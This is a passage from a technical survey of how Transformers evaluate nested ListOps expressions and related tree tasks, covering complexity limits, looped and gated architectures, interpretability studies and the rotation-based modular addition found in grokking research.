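The limit is asymptotic, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress, so it does not rule out exact answers on inputs below some length, and every benchmark has a longest input. It also concerns getting every input right. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks on which fixed-depth circuits must fail on some input from tasks on which they must fail on a fixed share of random inputs. The Boolean formula result shows only that ListOps belongs to the first group. Many random ListOps expressions have a small effective depth, and a nest of only SM operators needs just one flat sum. A shallow network could therefore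 score well on a random test set without contradicting any theorem.

### Using fewer rounds than levels

A network that works strictly from the inside out needs one round per level, but it can use fewer rounds by starting on outer lists before the inner ones are finished. In the running example, the MIN list contains 7, 9 and an unknown x, so its result is min(7, x). A network can store this as a table of ten entries, one for each possible x, before it has computed MAX. The SM list is 4 + y + 8 modulo 10, or (y + 2) modulo 10, which is also a table of ten entries. Combining the two tables gives one for (min(7, x) + 2) modulo 10, which covers both levels. When MAX turns out to be 5, a single lookup gives 7.

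With three levels this saves no rounds, but a chain of 16 lists, each inside the next, takes five rounds instead of 16. The first round produces a value for the innermost list and a table for each of the others. Each later round merges neighbouring pairs, halving the number of pieces from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, proved that a looped Transformer can evaluate any Boolean formula if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the formula's length. The formula has to be in postfix notation, where each operator follows its operands (so "1 OR 0" becomes "1 0 OR"). Every position then holds a truth value or an operator, and each operator's column has space for its result.

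A few initial layers find where each operator's two operands end and store pointers to those positions. In each pass of the loop that follows, every operator whose operands both have values reads them through its pointers and stores its own value. The number of levels in a balanced formula is about the logarithm of its length, so this procedure is enough. For lopsided formulas, the proof uses a parallel method called a pebble game, which halves the unresolved depth in every pass.

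This result is about Boolean formulas, but a version for ListOps seems plausible if lists have a bounded number of arguments, since a list with one missing argument still fits in a ten-entry table. The Transformer also needs the loops. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that repeating a fixed block of layers r times corresponds to a circuit whose depth grows in proportion to r, so a constant number of repetitions limits the model to TC0 again.

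The brackets or the postfix order spare a network most of the parsing. Jerad and colleagues also studied context-free languages in general, where a network has to determine whether a given grammar could have produced a string. The network then needs space to consider different ways of splitting the string, so they add blank tokens to the end of the input.

| Kind of language | Blank tokens for an input of length N | Loops |
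|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | N⁶ | log N |
| Unambiguous (at most one parse per string) | N³ | (log N)² |
| Unambiguous, at most one nested part per rule | N² | log N |
| Boolean formulas in postfix notation | none | log N |

These growth rates leave out constants. For an input of 100 tokens, N⁶ is a trillion and N³ is a million, so the general construction is impractical. ListOps is at the low end of this range because its brackets determine the tree.

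A proof that suitable weights exist does not mean that training will find them. When Jerad and colleagues trained networks on postfix formulas, the best of five fixed-depth networks reached 67% accuracy and the best looped network reached 75%, although the theorem shows that 100% is possible. On formulas in ordinary notation, looping made no real difference (80% without it and 78% with it).

### Evaluating one level per pass

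Ito and colleagues first chose the weights of a one-layer looped Transformer by hand so that each pass evaluates the deepest remaining lists. They proved that the model is correct on Boolean formulas of any depth, then tested whether training could produce such a solution.

In this setup, an opening bracket and its operator are separate tokens, so the running example becomes ( SM 4 ( MIN 7 ( MAX 2 5 ) 9 ) 8 ), which has 15 tokens. Each token starts as a vector with a 1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else.

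**Counting brackets.** For each position i, the network computes two running counts:

F(i) = opening brackets from the start up to i − closing brackets from the start up to i

B(i) = closing brackets from i to the end − opening brackets from i to the end

Position i belongs to a deepest list if the larger of F(i) and B(i) equals the highest value anywhere in the sequence. The mask P(i) is 1 for these positions and 0 for all others.

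| Token | ( | SM | 4 | ( | MIN | 7 | ( | MAX | 2 | 5 | ) | 9 | ) | 8 | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask selects ( MAX 2 5 ). Both counts are needed because F has already dropped at the closing bracket and B has not yet risen at the opening bracket.

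**Separating lists.** Several lists can be equally deep, so the network numbers each unbroken run of 1s in the mask and handles each run separately. In ListOps, two lists can be adjacent, which would merge their runs, so Ito and colleagues insert a blank token after every closing bracket.

**Gathering.** Within each run, attention without a softmax adds the vectors of the operator and its digits in the operator's column. The column of MAX now holds a tally of one MAX, one 2 and one 5. The tally does not record the order of the digits, but order doesn't matter for any of the four operators. A tally would not work for the First and Last operators of the other ListOps set, which depend on order.

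The feedforward part uses the tally to look up the answer, here the digit 5, and outputs the vector for it. It outputs a vector of zeros for every other column in the run.

**Writing back.** If x(i) is the current vector in column i and y(i) is the output of the feedforward part, the update is

new x(i) = (1 − P(i)) · x(i) + P(i) · y(i)

The gate replaces the old vector with the new one inside the deepest lists and leaves everything else unchanged. An ordinary Transformer layer can only add to the residual stream, so this gate changes the architecture.

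The same layer then runs again on the result. Dots mark columns that contain only zeros:

| Pass | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Start | ( SM 4 ( MIN 7 ( MAX 2 5 ) 9 ) 8 ) |
| After 1 | ( SM 4 ( MIN 7 · 5 · · · 9 ) 8 ) |
| After 2 | ( SM 4 · 5 · · · · · · · · 8 ) |
| After 3 | · 7 · · · · · · · · · · · · · |

Once the brackets are gone, both counts are zero everywhere and the network stops. The correctness proof is by induction. Each pass preserves the value of the whole expression and lowers its depth by one, so an expression of depth d reduces to its answer in d passes.

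This is bottom-up evaluation with exactly one round per level and without the table trick. Ito and colleagues note that depth grows roughly with the logarithm of length in their randomly generated data, so the number of passes stays small. On a long chain, it would grow in proportion to the length, whereas Jerad and colleagues' construction would still need only logarithmically many passes.

### Training the construction from random weights

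Ito and colleagues then trained the same architecture from random weights on ListOps expressions of depths 1 and 2. The depth-1 set contained all 4,400 possible lists of two or three digits, and each pass through the data also used 8,800 new random expressions of depth 2. Nine of the ten training runs converged. The networks reached 100% accuracy at every depth from 3 to 30, tested on 100 expressions per depth. The depth-30 expressions averaged 18,376 tokens.

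A perfect score on 100 expressions is still consistent with an error rate of about 3% at that depth. The weights are stronger evidence. During training, the network rounds its bracket weights to −1, 0 or 1, its attention weights to 0 or 1, and the vectors between passes. Ito and colleagues report that the trained networks recovered exactly the bracket weights of the hand-made solution, though their attention weights often differed. If the lookup is right for every possible list and only exact digits pass from one round to the next, depth 300 is no harder than depth 3. Without rounding, small errors could build up. A network that got each level right 99% of the time would get all 30 levels of a chain right only 74% of the time.

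The lookup also has most of the 4,416 parameters. Based on the dimensions Ito and colleagues give, the feedforward part has 4,240 of them, attention has 160, and the bracket count has 16, one for each token type.

To find out whether explicit brackets alone make the task easy, they trained other networks on the same expressions. Three were looped Transformers with standard softmax attention, each with a different way of encoding position. The fourth, CRvNN, has 521,611 parameters and learns which neighbouring items to merge by making gradual choices. These are the accuracies on ListOps:

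| Network | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues' network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looped Transformer, learned positions | 98% | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| Looped Transformer, RoPE | 100% | 43% | 15% | 8% |
| Looped Transformer, FIRE | 97% | 38% | 20% | 12% |
| CRvNN | 96% | 67% | 30% | 17% |

The researchers gave the looped Transformers the depth of each test expression, so the models ran for the correct number of passes. Their accuracy still fell to about 40% at depth 3, one level beyond training, and to around 10%, the rate of random guessing, by depth 10. Part of the 40% probably comes from depth-3 expressions with an effective depth of 2 or less.

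These baselines are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Only one of five training runs for each position encoding fitted both training depths on ListOps, so each looped row describes a single network. Ito and colleagues say that the other runs had not finished converging and do not claim that the architecture cannot fit the data. Training on only two depths was also unusually narrow. The Neural Data Router, which has gates but no bracket counter, stayed accurate on deeper expressions in a related task, but it was trained on five levels. The looped baselines would quite possibly do better if trained on more depths.

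The comparison shows that explicit brackets are not enough. But Ito and colleagues' network has the running counts, the hard mask, the rounding and the gate that overwrites columns, all of which the baselines lack. Their results do not separate the effects of these parts, so they do not show which ones a standard Transformer would need.

The running sums, the choice of the deepest lists, the separation into runs and the stopping rule were all built into the architecture. Training only had to discover which tokens count as +1 and −1, which tokens should reach the operator, and what each tally means. The training targets also placed the answer at the outermost operator, with zeros everywhere else. The result shows that gradient training can fill in the missing parts of a tree evaluator, but it gives much less evidence about whether an ordinary Transformer would find tree evaluation by itself.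 Ito and colleagues similarly note that their network counts brackets and does not infer the structure, so removing the brackets would change the problem entirely.

The limit of three arguments per list matters because it kept the number of tallies small enough for training to cover them all. Since the tally ignores order, the 4,400 lists of depth 1 reduce to 1,100 different tallies, all of which appeared in training. The test expressions were therefore new arrangements of lists that the network had already learned to evaluate. With up to 14 arguments per list, as in some test sets of *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, there would be about 7.8 million tallies, too many for training to cover in practice. The feedforward part would then have to learn a rule for MED or SM that also works on unfamiliar lists.

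### Writing out the intermediate values

A looped network gets more rounds of computation by running its layers again. A model that generates text gets them by writing tokens, since each new token takes another forward pass, which can read everything the model has written so far. The TC0 limit does not apply to such a model, because Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude networks that condition on their own earlier output.

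For the running example, the model could write 5, 5 and 7, the results of MAX, MIN and SM, in the order in which their closing brackets appear. The k-th value belongs to the k-th closing bracket, so the model can find the next bracket by counting. It then has to find the matching opening bracket, collect the digits directly inside the list, and fetch the earlier results of any lists nested there. A fixed number of layers can do all of this, however deep the expression is. A fixed-depth Transformer can therefore in principle evaluate any nested list, as long as it writes enough intermediate results.

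However, it writes one value per operation, while a looped network needs at most one pass per level. For the full tree with ten levels, it writes 1,023 values, while the looped network needs at most ten passes.

According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a fixed-depth Transformer that writes out intermediate steps stays within TC0 if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length and the tokens come from a fixed alphabet. For example, if the model writes log₂ n digits, there are 10 to the power log₂ n possible chains, or about n³·³², which is few enough for a circuit to check them all in parallel, without computing the tokens one after another. Yet logarithmically many loops are enough to evaluate a Boolean formula of any shape, because each loop updates the vectors in every column at once, while a written token passes on only one digit.

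He and colleagues tested the dependence on written steps with a task whose input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 called A5. The answer is the single rearrangement that results from doing them in order. As with SM, changing any one element always changes the answer, but here the order matters, so a network cannot add everything up in one step. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a shortcut is provably useless, because shallow circuits can do no better than guessing, which gives one right answer in 60.

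One study trained four-layer Transformers on sequences of 8 to 128 elements. Networks that learned to write the running product after each element were accurate at every length. Replacing the written products with content-free tokens at test time reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks that had to answer directly were accurate only on short sequences, and adding layers increased the length at which accuracy collapsed. Networks that wrote fewer than one step per element did not solve the task either.

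ListOps would not give such a clear result. MAX and MIN discard information, so a network could still get some answers right if its written values were replaced with filler, and nobody has established how many. Letting a network write out the steps also does not ensure that it learns them correctly. Kim and No's network wrote out the value of every operation and still failed on most expressions one level deeper than those in training.

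## What have researchers found inside Transformers trained on nested tasks?

Ordinary Transformers kept failing on algorithmic tasks whose solutions are easy to describe as a series of attention steps, so in 2021 Csordás and colleagues asked what an ordinary layer lacks. They thought that, besides shared weights and enough layers, a network needed two abilities. A column should be able to stay unchanged until its arguments are ready, and an attention head should be able to pick out the nearest matching column instead of spreading its weight over every match. They built a component for each ability and called the resulting network the Neural Data Router.

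### A gate for waiting and attention for the nearest match

In the running example, [SM 4 [MIN 7 [MAX 2 5 ] 9 ] 8 ], SM has nothing to do until MAX and MIN are finished. An ordinary layer still adds something to SM's column in every round, and the column has to carry the operator safely through all of it. The copy gate lets the column skip the layer. With h(i) for the vector in column i, F and G for two separate feedforward networks, and σ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, one layer computes:

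c(i) = LayerNorm(h(i) + attention output for column i)

u(i) = LayerNorm(F(c(i)))

g(i) = σ(G(c(i)))

new h(i) = g(i) · u(i) + (1 − g(i)) · h(i)

LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. The gate g(i) has one entry for each entry of the vector, and the multiplications in the last line are entry by entry. An entry keeps its old value where the gate is 0 and takes the new value where it is 1. Ito and colleagues' later network uses the same form of update but computes a hard 0-or-1 mask from bracket counts, whereas here the network has to learn when to open the gate.

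The gate G takes the attention output as input, so whether a column updates can depend on what the other columns contain. For example, the gate on SM's column can stay closed because one of SM's arguments is unfinished. Csordás and colleagues also start the gate's bias at −3. Since σ(−3) is about 0.05, an untrained network keeps roughly 95% of every vector at each layer and has to learn when to change it.

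Geometric attention replaces the softmax. For the query q(i) of column i and the key k(j) of column j, the head first computes a matching probability, then discounts it by every nearer match:

P(i, j) = σ(k(j) · q(i))

A(i, j) = P(i, j) × the product of (1 − P(i, n)) over all columns n nearer to i than j is

If three columns each match with probability 0.9, the nearest gets a weight of 0.9, the next 0.09 and the furthest 0.009. A softmax with equal scores would give each a third. The weights need not add up to 1, so when no column matches, the head adds almost nothing. When two columns are equally far away, the one on the right counts as nearer, and a column cannot attend to itself. The full version adds a learned term that lets each column favor matches on its left or right, which Csordás and colleagues found crucial in practice.

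Searching for the nearest match works on nested lists only if the network solves the inner lists first. In the running example, the 7 belongs to MIN, which is the nearest operator to its left. The 9 also belongs to MIN, but the nearest operator to its left is MAX. The nearest-operator rule works for the 9 only once MAX's column looks like a value instead of an operator.

### Does it evaluate deeper lists?

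To test this on ListOps, Csordás and colleagues needed expressions whose answers depend on their deepest levels. For each expression they computed the "dependency depth", which is the depth of the tree that remains after removing every branch that no operation selects. MIN and MAX each select one argument, MED selects one or two, and SM selects all of them. They generated equal numbers of expressions for each dependency depth. Training went up to depth 5, validation used depth 6, and the tests used depths 7 and 8 (the paper's appendix lists only 7). All expressions had at most 50 tokens and five arguments per list.

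Dependency depth is a much better measure than written depth, but it only approximates the work a solver has to do. In the paper's example, [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9 ] ], the median of 4, 8, 5 and 9 is 6.5, which rounds down to 6. MED selects the 5 and the 8, so the measure ignores the MAX branch and the dependency depth is 1. But a solver still has to determine that MAX's result is at least 8, because if it were 3, the answer would be 4. Dependency depth can also overestimate the work, since it counts an SM inside an SM as two levels although one flat sum gives the answer.

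These are the average accuracies over five training runs, each with a million training expressions:

| Network | Layers in training | Depths 1–5 | Depths 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4 | 99% | 71% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 4 | 100% | 57% |
| Transformer | 6 | 98% | 74% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 6 | 98% | 79% |
| Transformer, copy gate and mixed positions | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Neural Data Router | 20 | 100% | 99% |

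The Neural Data Router shares its weights across layers, so it can run for more steps than it did in training. Csordás and colleagues ran it for 24 steps on the test expressions.

The gate and the new attention may not account for the whole gap between 74% and 99% in the table, because the number of layers also changes. A six-layer network that needs a layer for each level cannot finish an expression of depth 7 or 8, whatever attention it uses. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say they could not get ungated networks of comparable size to perform well even on the training depths. So the gate may help partly by making deep networks trainable, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the benefit of letting a position wait for its inputs.

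A six-layer Transformer's 74% accuracy on these expressions is also a little surprising. One possible reason is that nested operations of the same type can merge. If the operators along a chain were chosen at random, 3 in 16 neighbouring pairs would be a MAX in a MAX, a MIN in a MIN or an SM in an SM, so a chain of seven would lose about one level on average. The model probably gets some of the remaining correct answers by partly evaluating the expression and then guessing well.

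A simpler task from the same paper gives cleaner evidence about layers. In compositional table lookup, the input is one of eight symbols and a chain of functions, each a fixed random table that maps symbols to symbols. The input "101 d a b" asks for d applied to 101, then a applied to the result, then b. Csordás and colleagues trained on chains of up to five functions, tested on chains of nine and ten, and varied the number of layers in their network:

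| Layers | Chains of 1–5 | Chains of 9–10, symbol written first | Chains of 9–10, symbol written last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 62% |
| 8 | 100% | 23% | 24% |

All four networks look identical on chains of training length. On the long chains, accuracy falls sharply when a network has fewer layers than it needs to apply ten functions, plus one or two to gather and read out the answer. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. There is no similar layer count for the ListOps network.

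### The published ListOps trace

Csordás and colleagues then looked at the attention weights and gates of a trained Neural Data Router on one expression, which has five lists nested up to four deep:

| List | Arguments in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | 2, 4, 0, 8, 9 | 9 |
| MIN | 1, 7, 4, MAX's result | 1 |
| First MED | MIN's result, 7 | 4 |
| Second MED | 8, 5, 8 | 8 |
| SM (outermost) | first MED's result, 5, second MED's result, 0, 7 | 4 (the sum is 24) |

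One of the network's 16 heads, head 13, seems to connect arguments to operators by having each ready argument attend to its operator. Other heads seem to bring the result back to the operator's column.

| Step | What the attention maps show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The digits in the MAX list and the second MED list attend to their operators. In the MIN list, the 1, 7 and 4 attend to MIN, but the unfinished MAX does not. |
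| 1 | Head 5 copies the 9 into MAX's column. |
| 2 | Head 7 seems to copy an 8 into the second MED's column. |
| 3 | MAX's column now appears as an argument of MIN. |
| 6 | Head 3 copies the 1 into MIN's column, and MIN's result and the 7 appear as arguments of the first MED. |
| 7 | Heads 3 and 5 bring the 1 and the 7 into the first MED's column. |

The gates open in the same order, first for MAX and the second MED, which are in separate branches and do not depend on each other, and then further up the tree. The attention hardly changes after eight or nine steps, which is about two steps for each of the four levels, one to mark the arguments and one to write the result.

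The trace looks much like bottom-up evaluation, with the result of each list stored at its operator. The MIN list already contains a 1, so MIN returns 1 unless MAX gives 0, a detail that Csordás and colleagues do not discuss. The network still computed the 9, as a plain tree evaluator would. But the example is poor evidence that MIN *used* the 9, because any other non-zero digit would give the same answer.

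The evidence comes only from attention and gate maps for one expression, and Csordás and colleagues focused on the heads that seemed to take part in the main computation. They did not train a probe to check that MAX's column holds a 9 after step 1, or change that column to see whether the answer changed too. The maps also reveal the least about the hardest steps. MAX, MIN and the second MED can each get their result by copying a digit already in the list, which the attention maps can show. But the first MED has to turn a 1 and a 7 into a 4, and SM has to add five numbers modulo 10. Attention can bring these numbers together, but the feedforward part presumably does the arithmetic, which the maps cannot show.

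Csordás and colleagues also found some of the same attention patterns, at least on some examples, in the ordinary Transformer with relative positions, which gets only 79% of the deeper expressions right. Readable, tree-shaped attention therefore cannot explain why one network generalises and the other does not.

Csordás and colleagues' reading of attention maps is better supported in the lookup task, because they tested it by changing the design. A Transformer with the gate and relative positions got 99% on long chains when the symbol came first, but 19% when it came last. The maps suggested that the network had learned to look for the final function at a fixed distance from the last column, where it collects the answer. When the symbol comes last, the final function is near the start of the input, so its distance from the last column grows with the chain. They then let each column choose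 between relative and absolute positions. Accuracy with the symbol last rose to 98%, and accuracy with the symbol first fell only to 98%. This is stronger evidence than a map alone, though still indirect.

### Climbing a tree one step per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, did run causal tests, but on a different tree problem. Their network reads the edges of a 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal leaf and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It is an ordinary left-to-right Transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

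This task has no operators, but its dependency is like that of a nested list. To choose the first step, the network has to determine which child of the root leads to the goal, and the edges near the root don't contain that information. One tree in the paper has root 10, goal 9 and the path 10 → 3 → 1 → 15 → 9, so the network has to work out the 3 before it writes anything.

Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the network works backward from the goal to the root. In the first layer, the attention head copies the first node of each edge into the column of the second, so the column for the 9 in "15 → 9" also records the 15. The head also copies the goal into the last column, where the network has to produce the next step. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies over the node that edge starts from. On this tree, layer 2 finds 15, layer 3 finds 1, layer 4 finds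 3 and layer 5 reaches the root. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in these later layers "deduction heads" and the whole procedure "backward chaining".

Probing results support the account of the first layer. A linear probe for reading the whole edge from the second node's column had an F1 score of 0.11 before the layer and 1.00 after it. At the first node's column, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected in a left-to-right model, because the second node has not appeared yet.

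For the climbing itself they used causal scrubbing, a variant of activation patching that tests a stated hypothesis. Their hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node that lies ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. If so, the output of the layer-3 head should depend on the tree only through the node two edges above the goal, and two otherwise different trees that share this node should be interchangeable. They took the head's output from one such tree, put it into the run on the other, and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

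recovered share = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss)

The random loss is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. The share is 1 if the swap does not raise the network's loss and 0 if the loss rises to the random loss. For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 1.

Five edges is one fewer than the number of layers because the first layer does the preparation. Trees with 16 nodes can have longer paths, and the network is also highly accurate on those, so it must do something else there. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it also climbs from other nodes at the same time, in columns that are otherwise unused at that moment. The last column can then use a piece of path from one of these climbs that runs from near the root down to where its own climb ended. The network has learned a method similar to the trick in the last section, where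 a solver works on outer lists before it knows the inner values. When that is not enough, the network uses a heuristic and checks which children of the current node are leaves. A leaf that is not the goal is a dead end, so this check is often enough for a good guess.

The network combines an exact procedure with guesswork, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. On longer paths, the backward-chaining hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but not all of the network's behaviour.

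### A network that tries every assignment

Brinkmann and colleagues found a procedure that a programmer might have written, but Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, found one that most programmers would avoid because efficient methods exist for the problem. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses with two literals each, such as (x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2), and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, and half of them could be satisfied. The network had two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second, and it classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

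The first layer parses the formula. The second literal in each clause attends to itself and to the literal before it, so its column ends up representing the whole clause. In the second layer, the last column, where the network outputs its answer, attends mostly to these columns. Attention maps were enough to show these steps, but they did not explain how the second layer computes the answer, because its attention varies little between formulas and the answer comes from the feedforward part.

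Palumbo and colleagues therefore examined the feedforward part's 512 hidden neurons. Only 34 noticeably affected the answer, and all of them pushed it towards "satisfiable". Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and each neuron responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the answer "satisfiable", so the network in effect checks all the assignments at once and takes the OR of the results. This works because the formulas are so small; every additional variable doubles the number of assignments.

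They tested this account by writing it as a program and replacing the network's activations with the program's output. For the first layer, the program's list of clauses matched what they could decode from the activations on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two literals. When they replaced the layer with the program, translating each clause into its average vector, the final answer changed for about 4% of formulas.

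Palumbo and colleagues got a more awkward result for the second layer, where they tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that *lower* a neuron's activity.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
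| Formulas where the description gets the pattern of active neurons wrong | about 31% | about 18% |
| Formulas where using the description in place of the layers changes the answer | about 0.3% | about 1.3% |

All of these error rates are upper confidence limits. The simple description describes the neurons less accurately but reproduces the network's answers better, probably because an OR needs only one active neuron, so most mistakes about individual neurons don't change the final answer. An account of a network can therefore reproduce its outputs almost perfectly and still be wrong about its internal workings on nearly a third of inputs.

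Palumbo and colleagues treat a neuron as active above 0.5, but they had to set active neurons to 2 in the replacement to get these figures. Without this increase, the answer changed for about 13% of formulas with the simple lists and about 25% with the decision trees. So the strength of a neuron's response seems to carry information that a true-or-false description leaves out.

### Checking the order in which a network writes its answers

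Kim and No studied the order in which the ListOps network scored earlier fills in its intermediate results, not the network's internals. Judging that order requires knowing the right one in advance. Their networks are masked diffusion models, which start with every position of the answer hidden and fill the positions in over several passes, in any order. In the running example, the answer is again the three results 5, 5 and 7. The usual rule for choosing the next position, confidence-based decoding, picks the one where the model gives its top candidate the highest probability.

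A model's most confident position may depend on results it has not yet computed. If a MAX list has a visible 9, the model can safely answer 9 while the inner lists are still blank, because 9 is the highest possible value. But it might be nearly as confident about a list where the early answer is only likely to be right.

Addition shows the danger most clearly. To add two 32-digit numbers, a solver has to work from the right, because each digit depends on the carry from below. Usually the carry is easy to predict from the next few digits. It is hard only where a long run of digit pairs each add up to 9, since such a run passes a carry along unchanged. Kim and No tested additions with runs of at least 28 such pairs:

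| Training method | Most confident digit first | Rightmost digit first |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL | 2.6% | 3.0% |

PUMA and PAPL both adapt training to confidence-based decoding. PUMA trains on the partly filled answers that this decoding would produce, and PAPL gives more weight to positions where the model is already confident. Almost every error by the first two networks was off by exactly 1 and occurred at the top of the run, where the model had committed to a digit before filling in the run below. Because the correct order is known, Kim and No could impose it on the same trained networks. The PUMA network then made no errors, so it had learned the arithmetic and its earlier errors came from the decoding order. The PAPL network still failed, so the order was not its main problem.

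ListOps does not behave like addition with PUMA. In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and No trained a much smaller ListOps network, with three layers and 1.4 million parameters, on 20,000 expressions of depths 1 to 5, deliberately including few of the deeper ones. They compared confidence-based decoding with a bottom-up order that fills in the deepest lists first, and scored the results as strictly as they did for the larger network.

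| Training method | Depth 3, by confidence | Depth 3, bottom-up | Depth 5, by confidence | Depth 5, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 42.6% | 40.6% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| PAPL | 30.2% | 32.2% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| PUMA | 20.6% | 17.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The correct order made little difference, and at depth 3 it was slightly worse for two of the three. At depth 5 the best gain was 12 more expressions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance, and filling in positions in a random order gave similar scores. So the ListOps results don't show that confidence-based decoding picks a bad order, but they do show that training towards that rule hurts, and hurts more as depth increases. The PUMA network's accuracy is half that of random masking at depth 3 and about a twentieth at depth 5.

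Kim and No conclude that these small networks had not properly learned the individual steps for deep expressions. Working from the bottom up makes each step easy in principle, because once the inner values are written, the next one depends on a single list, however deep the whole expression is. But finding the right digits in the input and the right earlier results in the answer still gets harder with depth. The larger network, trained on ten times as many expressions, was nearly perfect at depth 5, so this ability to find the right values improves with size and data. Its accuracy collapsed one level deeper, however, which suggests that it did not learn a general rule for finding them either.

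### What the networks have in common

| Network | Attention reaches | Where it stores intermediate results | Layers per step | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues, ListOps | the whole input | the operator's column | about two | none |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, paths in trees | earlier columns only | the second node of each edge, then the last column | one | swapping head outputs between trees |
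| Palumbo and colleagues, 2-SAT | earlier columns only | the second literal of each clause | one to parse, one to evaluate | replacing layers with a program |

All three networks keep intermediate results in particular columns, and which columns they use depends on how far attention reaches. The two left-to-right networks store the result for an edge or a clause at its last informative token. The Neural Data Router, whose attention covers the whole input, stores a list's value at its operator. A left-to-right model cannot do this, because the operator comes before the rest of the list.

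Several of these networks also work in parallel. The Neural Data Router evaluates separate branches in the same steps, the path network climbs from several nodes at once, and the 2-SAT network parses ten clauses in one layer and tries all 32 assignments in the next. In the ListOps trace, an outer operation collects the arguments that are ready but does not produce a result until the last one arrives. The path network, by contrast, starts on pieces of path that may turn out to be unnecessary, which lets it handle some paths longer than its layers would otherwise allow.

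The number of layers limits how long a chain the network can follow in the lookup task and in the path network's main procedure, though the number of layers needed per step differs. Climbing one edge is a single lookup, which one head can do in one layer. Evaluating a list means finding several arguments and then combining them, which takes about two layers in the ListOps trace. Depth was not an issue for the 2-SAT network because every formula has the same two levels, an AND of ORs.

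The path network is also relevant to the argument for sharing weights. Because its layers have separate parameters, training had to produce a deduction head in each layer from the second to the sixth, learning the same operation up to five times. Csordás and colleagues had warned about this duplication. The network still learned to climb the tree, but running its last layer a few more times would not obviously let it climb further, whereas the Neural Data Router could go from 20 steps to 24 without further training.

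## What does a known solution let researchers check?

Brinkmann and colleagues could test their account of the path network because they knew which node was one, two or three edges above the goal in every tree. Researchers who favour small algorithmic tasks say this kind of knowledge is their main reason for using them, though some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

A ListOps generator can record the intermediate results as labels, and it can change one digit in an input to produce the matched pairs that patching needs. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the fast methods for finding circuits need a clean and a corrupted version of every example, and good pairs are so hard to make from ordinary question-and-answer data that this work has largely been confined to a standard set of tasks.

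Small models also take so little compute that researchers can train them many times from different random starting weights. If five runs all learn the same procedure, it probably comes from the task and the architecture rather than from chance.

Third, researchers can write down candidate procedures before looking inside a network, then choose inputs on which the candidates disagree. For [MAX 3 [MIN 8 6 ] 1 ], full evaluation gives 6, ignoring the nested list gives 3, reporting the largest digit anywhere gives 8, and guessing from the outermost operator gives 9. The network's answer to one such expression can rule out three of the four candidates, unless it matches the remaining one by accident. The network may still use a procedure that the researchers didn't list.

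Researchers can also check whether a proposed explanation of how a network works is correct. They can do this directly only if someone built the network to use a known mechanism. If the network learned its own mechanism, they have to test the explanation indirectly, as Palumbo and colleagues did when they replaced layers with a program.

### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known success of this approach involves modular addition, the operation that SM performs in ListOps. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign, and it outputs one of 113 possible answers. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so the researchers could train on 30% of them, test on all the others, and know the network's error rate exactly.

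The trained network adds two numbers modulo 113 by treating each number as an angle. A programmer would instead add them and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, and a network could also store a table of all the pairs. Neel Nanda, who worked out the algorithm, has said he did not expect the network to use angles.

The method is easier to follow modulo 10. The ten digits can be placed evenly around a circle, 36° apart, so that 7 is at 252° and 6 is at 216°. Adding these angles gives 468°. A full turn is 360°, so 468° is the same direction as 108°, the position of 3. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 10 from 13.

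The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it cannot just add the angles. It combines them using two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

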